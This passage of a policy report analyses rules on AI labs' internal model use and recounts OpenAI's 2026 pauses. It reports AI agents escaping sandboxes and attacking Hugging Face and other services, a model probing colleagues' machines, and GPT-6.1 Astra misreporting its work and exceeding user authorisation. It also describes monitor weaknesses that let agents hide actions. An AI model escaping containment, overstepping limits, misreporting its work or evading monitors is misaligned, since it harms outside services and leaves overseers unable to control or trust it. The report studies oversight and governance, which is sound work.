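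According to Pistillo, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. In the 240-day example, six months would be most of a development cycle, so model B could be nearly finished before a rule triggered by release applied to model A. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which shows that METR's concern about models acting on their own was justified. There is much less evidence for a secret intelligence explosion, but outsiders would struggle to find any because of the secrecy.

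One argument against regulation is that companies need to keep their research secret. Competitors and foreign spies would value a description of what an internal model can do and how staff use it, and a government office that collected these descriptions from every leading company would be an obvious target. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason not to report to the government at all, since officials already handle confidential information about banks and weapons. California's legislature accepted the argument for secrecy, so the public can't tell whether anyone is reading the companies' summaries.

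Small developers could fairly object to the cost of a quarterly summary, but the revenue test exempts them. The largest developers have a poor case, because a summary costs very little compared with a frontier training run. Requiring approval would be a much greater burden, because it could delay both products and safety research.

The most serious difficulty is inspection, because internal use grows gradually and has no clear starting point like a release date. One researcher might try an early version of A, then a team, and within a month the whole company depends on it. An inspector would have to decide when "extensive" use began and which of thousands of tasks contributed to B. A broad definition would cover even someone using A to summarise a contract, but companies could evade a narrow one by describing AI research as something else.

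The state laws avoid this by letting the company define the important terms. That makes them workable, but it also means a company could comply with all three while A built B at any speed. A middle course may be to require companies to record one or two dates, such as when they finished training a model and when staff first used it to develop another. An auditor could check those dates against computer logs without judging how dangerous A is. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could also check them, but only while the companies give them access.

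### Reporting how far research is automated

None of the state laws requires companies to report how much of their AI research is done by AI. A company could go from automating 30% of that research to 95% between two summaries without disclosing either figure. Several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed preferred mandatory reports on automation to red lines, and OpenAI has proposed requiring companies to report on RSI.

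The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has suggested metrics to track how far companies have automated AI research, and how this affects the pace of progress and people's ability to oversee it. The metrics include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them.

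Any of these figures could mislead on its own. The capital share would rise if chips became more expensive, even if AI did no more of the work. Researchers who spend less time coding might be setting better goals for their agents, or they might be approving results they haven't read. A low count of subversion incidents could mean the models behave well or the monitoring is poor. The figures would be more informative together. If the capital share rose sharply, people spent less time checking each result, and progress sped up, officials would have a reason to ask questions well before anyone agreed whether to call it RSI.

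Officials would also learn more from trends than from single values, as with the speed-up estimates, so companies would have to measure the same things in the same way each time. Companies have little reason to do that voluntarily if a regulator might intervene because of the results. A state could add the metrics to the quarterly summaries it already receives without defining self-improvement. Illinois's auditors could then check the figures against company records, provided the legislature put the new requirement in the section they audit.

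## OpenAI in 2026: a shelved release and paused training

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their environment during internal testing and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune reported that they also attacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The July attack happened during the company's own testing, so withholding a product from the public couldn't have prevented it.

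OpenAI itself decided to pause several parts of its work that summer and autumn and to cancel a release in September. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay GPT-6 Astra, which sounds like giving notice rather than asking permission.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | What allowed work to resume |
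|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Staff use of the model | Work on its training, tests and monitoring | Better results in a replay of earlier failures |
| Response to the Hugging Face attack, July | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use internet tools | Runs without those abilities | A review of each workload |
| Astra, 7 August | Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Astra work that met them | Moving each workload to a more secure environment |
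| RL training, announced 18 August | RL on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Hardened environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| Most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluations and internal use with tools | Released products, apparently | Break-out tests and repairs |
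| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Its October release | Plans for more RL on the same base model | OpenAI released a later model instead |

### July and August

OpenAI publicly disclosed the first pause on 20 July, several weeks after it had ended and staff had regained limited access to the long-running model. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry that spring.

When staff replayed the model's earlier failures, the new safeguards still missed a few actions, which OpenAI rated low-severity. In one case, the model tried without a good reason to get into machines that other employees were using. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out, and it seems to have been harmless mostly by luck.

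When the new monitor pauses a session, the user reviews it and can resume it if the alarm was false. This is a very small-scale development gate, usually controlled by the person waiting for the result.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. Agents run code to carry out experiments, so for a short time the restrictions probably both slowed automated research and made it safer.

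The Astra decision was different because Astra had taken no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from early evidence that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it held back Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. It is also the clearest example from these months of a company restricting a model's development because of something the model might do but had not yet done.

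On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in RL training. The largest planned run remained on hold while staff used smaller runs to look for evidence that the model would behave well. That run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved projects to the more secure environments.

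The pause delayed the training of new models, but it doesn't seem to have interrupted the research behind them. OpenAI still ran a record number of experiments per researcher that August, though the figure covers the whole month and researchers had more compute than before. During a pause, researchers can still have agents write better code and build better environments for the next training run. A two-week pause may therefore delay the next model by two weeks but also make it a little better.

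### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic took longer to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough to continue at its current pace. On 31 August, Anthropic said in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

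OpenAI had mainly paused training by model, stopping RL on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic paused training on certain types of task and presumably kept training the same models in its other environments. Anthropic's approach interrupts less training, and it may remove most of the danger if most of it comes from a few kinds of task.

Those tasks are hard to identify. OpenAI's long-running model had escaped its sandbox while working on a benchmark for training small language models, which doesn't sound like a dangerous assignment. An environment that teaches a model to do AI research could also look low-risk from a cybersecurity standpoint and so stay in use during a pause like Anthropic's. A pause aimed at break-ins would then barely affect the process by which each model helps build the next.

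### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

If this was the most serious kind of alert, staff took about two hours longer than the 30-minute limit OpenAI had set in August. The consequences seem to have been minor this time. But agents can do a lot in two hours if they work much faster than people, and faster detectors won't do much to shorten a delay caused by the people responding.

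OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and said it had stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models. This pause probably came closer than the others to interrupting recursive self-improvement (RSI), even on the loosest reading of the term. Without tools, a model can suggest an experiment but can't run it, so OpenAI's researchers temporarily lost their best agents, though they presumably still had weaker ones.

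It is less clear how much training stopped. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference". The statement didn't mention pretraining, which may never have stopped. The word "internal" also suggests that customers could use the released models throughout the pause.

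The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI says it lasted 11 days, counting from the incident rather than the disclosure. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed, which was too late for the public to object.

OpenAI was able to resume training after a series of tests in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, restricted network access further and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the tests also helped people outside the company.

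OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out a route that takes some effort, and the long-running model had spent an hour looking for one.

Outsiders had only partly checked the defences. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

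According to InfoCom, the company later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it had accepted without knowing whether other labs held themselves to similar standards. The disadvantage was modest. In the 240-day example, losing 11 days would lengthen the cycle by less than 5%, and only if all other work stopped too.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release because of what its safety researchers had found in internal tests.

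Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go beyond what a user had authorised, for example by continuing with a task without asking or by using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Other behaviour had improved. Mint reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, which is plausible because a model that has learned to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. The long-running model had also been persistent and had disregarded limits.

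OpenAI confirmed the decision on 18 November, when it gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. There is less direct evidence of what happened to the model afterwards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Journal as reporting that OpenAI "hopes to use the same base model" for further RL and for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, came from that base.

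Keeping the base model, which has been through pretraining but not RL, was a reasonable choice. If the deception and overreach came mainly from RL, as the trade-off suggests, then returning to the base model removes most of the problem and avoids repeating the longest stage of training.

It also means that the release gate worked as intended, keeping a model that would have misreported its work from reaching users. OpenAI lost one round of RL and a product launch, but it could continue developing the successor almost without a break.

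An unreleased model can influence the next one through more than its base model. Staff could use it as a research agent, to write training data, or to grade other models' answers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it used GPT-6.1 Astra in any of these ways. By then the company required an alignment evaluation before giving Astra wider internal use, and a model that failed the release tests might have failed that one too. But Jain said the bar is particularly high for models that go to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This implies that a model could fall short of that bar and still be good enough for employees.

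The two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public would do at least as much damage in a system that helps design its successor. A customer who gets a misleading report on a coding task has a bug to find, but a researcher who gets one may build the error into the next model.

Jain's stated reasons concerned the model's behavior and did not include how much it could speed up research. OpenAI would presumably have released a better-behaved model in October as planned, even if its abilities were the same or greater.

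According to thezvi's paraphrase, Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the "normal course" of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He has a point, since a coding agent that misstates what it has done is a poor product whatever one thinks about AI risk. But because OpenAI's commercial interests and safety standards both favoured holding the model back, this case tests the company's restraint less than would a model that customers love and the safety team doesn't trust.

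thezvi counted the decision as good news and suggested that Anthropic, which he thought had the stronger models at the time, should respond by holding back its own next large models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. In the event, both companies released new frontier models in November. Even if Anthropic had agreed, a truce over releases would have let both companies go on using their private models for research.

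### A safety case before training continues

On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI proposed a much earlier check. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody predicted, which makes a rigorous argument hard to write.

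Suppose the company wants to begin RL on model B. Under the guidelines, the training team first writes down why the run is safe, covering how it will train B to behave, how it will contain B and how it will monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of what this involves:

- Agents and people go through the training tasks and repair those that a model could pass by cheating.
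- Staff track how often B recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they would block the run.
- Automated graders don't see B's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns a better score by sounding innocent could learn to hide its intentions.
- Partly trained versions of B attack the sandbox that is meant to hold it, so that staff can close the gaps.
- The company stores a record of everything the agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

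Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior people, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues AI training safety guidelines"), a Chinese news article by 卜, reports these details and adds that the executives in charge of a run would be held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews.

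The veto is a considerable change because it would let the head of safety stop a run alone. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the safety advisers make recommendations that the company's leadership can overrule. The guidelines also cover far more runs. The older rules, set out in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), require safeguards during development only for systems that reach the Critical level, whereas the new documentation would be required for every frontier RL run, whatever the model's rating.

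It would also cover a step that the GPT-6.1 Astra decision left open, which is doing more RL on the same base model. The training team would first have to explain why the next run wouldn't produce the same deception. Under another guideline, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, staff should be able to trace everything that a misaligned model has contributed to later, such as training data or grades, and undo the effects if necessary. That would be hard at a company where models are used in nearly everything, but without it, an error could pass from model to model long after the company had withdrawn the one that made it.

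Some of the guidelines seem to respond to the incident of 20 September. For example, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This would help if the person on call were asleep, but it might not if someone acknowledged the alert at once and then spent two hours working out what it meant, because the acknowledgement would prevent the automatic pause. A stricter rule would pause the run first and let people restart it once they had an explanation.

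If staff discover something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on it. The break-out tests during the September pause show how easily a safety case could be undermined. OpenAI had rebuilt its research environments in August, but its agents found new ways out a few weeks later. A safety case written at the beginning of September might have been wrong even if it was careful and honest, so the value of a safety case depends heavily on how hard someone has tried to break the system it describes.

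The guidelines' main gap is that they don't cover deployment. OpenAI said they apply only to RL training, not to internal or external deployment, The Indian Express reports. They would have applied to the run that went wrong in September, but not to the staff use of the long-running model that OpenAI paused before July. Once model B had finished training, the safety case would no longer cover its work on model C.

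OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines and while it was still putting them into practice. It cited security tests, repairs and better monitoring as its reasons. These would all belong in a safety case, but OpenAI hasn't published one for the resumed runs, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone wrote a dissenting report or considered a veto.

By 18 November, OpenAI had filled some of the gap. It wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. It added that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them, but it did not commit to either. The people who judge the evidence still work for OpenAI, apart from any directors who take part.

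That might change in 2027. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start a joint safety standards body early that year, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could do much more about RSI if it examined the safety cases for training runs and internal use than if it reviewed only the models companies wanted to sell.
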